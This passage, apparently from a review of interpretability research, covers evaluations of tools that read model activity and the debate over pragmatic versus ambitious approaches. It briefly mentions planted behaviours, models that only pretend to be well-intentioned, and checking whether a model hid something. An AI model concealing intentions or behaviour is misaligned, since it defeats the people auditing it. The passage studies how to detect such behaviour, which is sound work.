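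Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because the training that plants them can leave obvious traces in a model's activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short program that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one response in 30 was wrong, so the original names had evidently misled Gemma.

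The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another model to predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. This second model always saw the original conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activity: SAEs, the natural language descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, and models trained to answer questions about activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The natural language descriptions did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

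Karvonen and colleagues also checked four problems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with their descriptions, including the English questions that got Russian answers. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the descriptions revealed something that behaviour couldn't, though they might still help someone choose between several good guesses.

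The comparison excluded every method that changes a model's activity, because changing it would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting the result. But the strongest evidence about single neurons and learned features came from such changes. For example, when researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature, the model named another state's capital. The comparison therefore counts against reading activity as a way to find causes, but it did not test methods that change activity.

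### Should success on tasks decide?

The Google DeepMind team thinks researchers should judge methods by tests like these, which it calls proxy tasks, meaning objective tasks that stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct a network's activity but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Once the team tried SAEs on tasks, it found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complex ones only when those fail.

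*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, replies that understanding matters most when behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is well-intentioned or only pretending to be. The essay compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a little at a time, and internal analysis to using a debugger. It proposes other measures of progress, such as whether a network still works when researchers replace its activations with values predicted from their explanations. On the strictest such measures, every existing method scores zero. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that judging methods by their performance on tasks will favour those that beat behavioural baselines over those that produce understanding.

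The comparisons so far can't settle this, because each needed a known answer, and in Pando and the study by Karvonen and colleagues that answer was a fact about the model's behaviour. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can run the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model knew that it was hiding something. They still regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign, and advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

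Success on a task is also weak evidence that people can understand what a tool finds. In AuditBench, Pando and the study by Karvonen and colleagues, language models read the tools' outputs and made the guesses, so a tool could have scored well even if no person could understand its findings.
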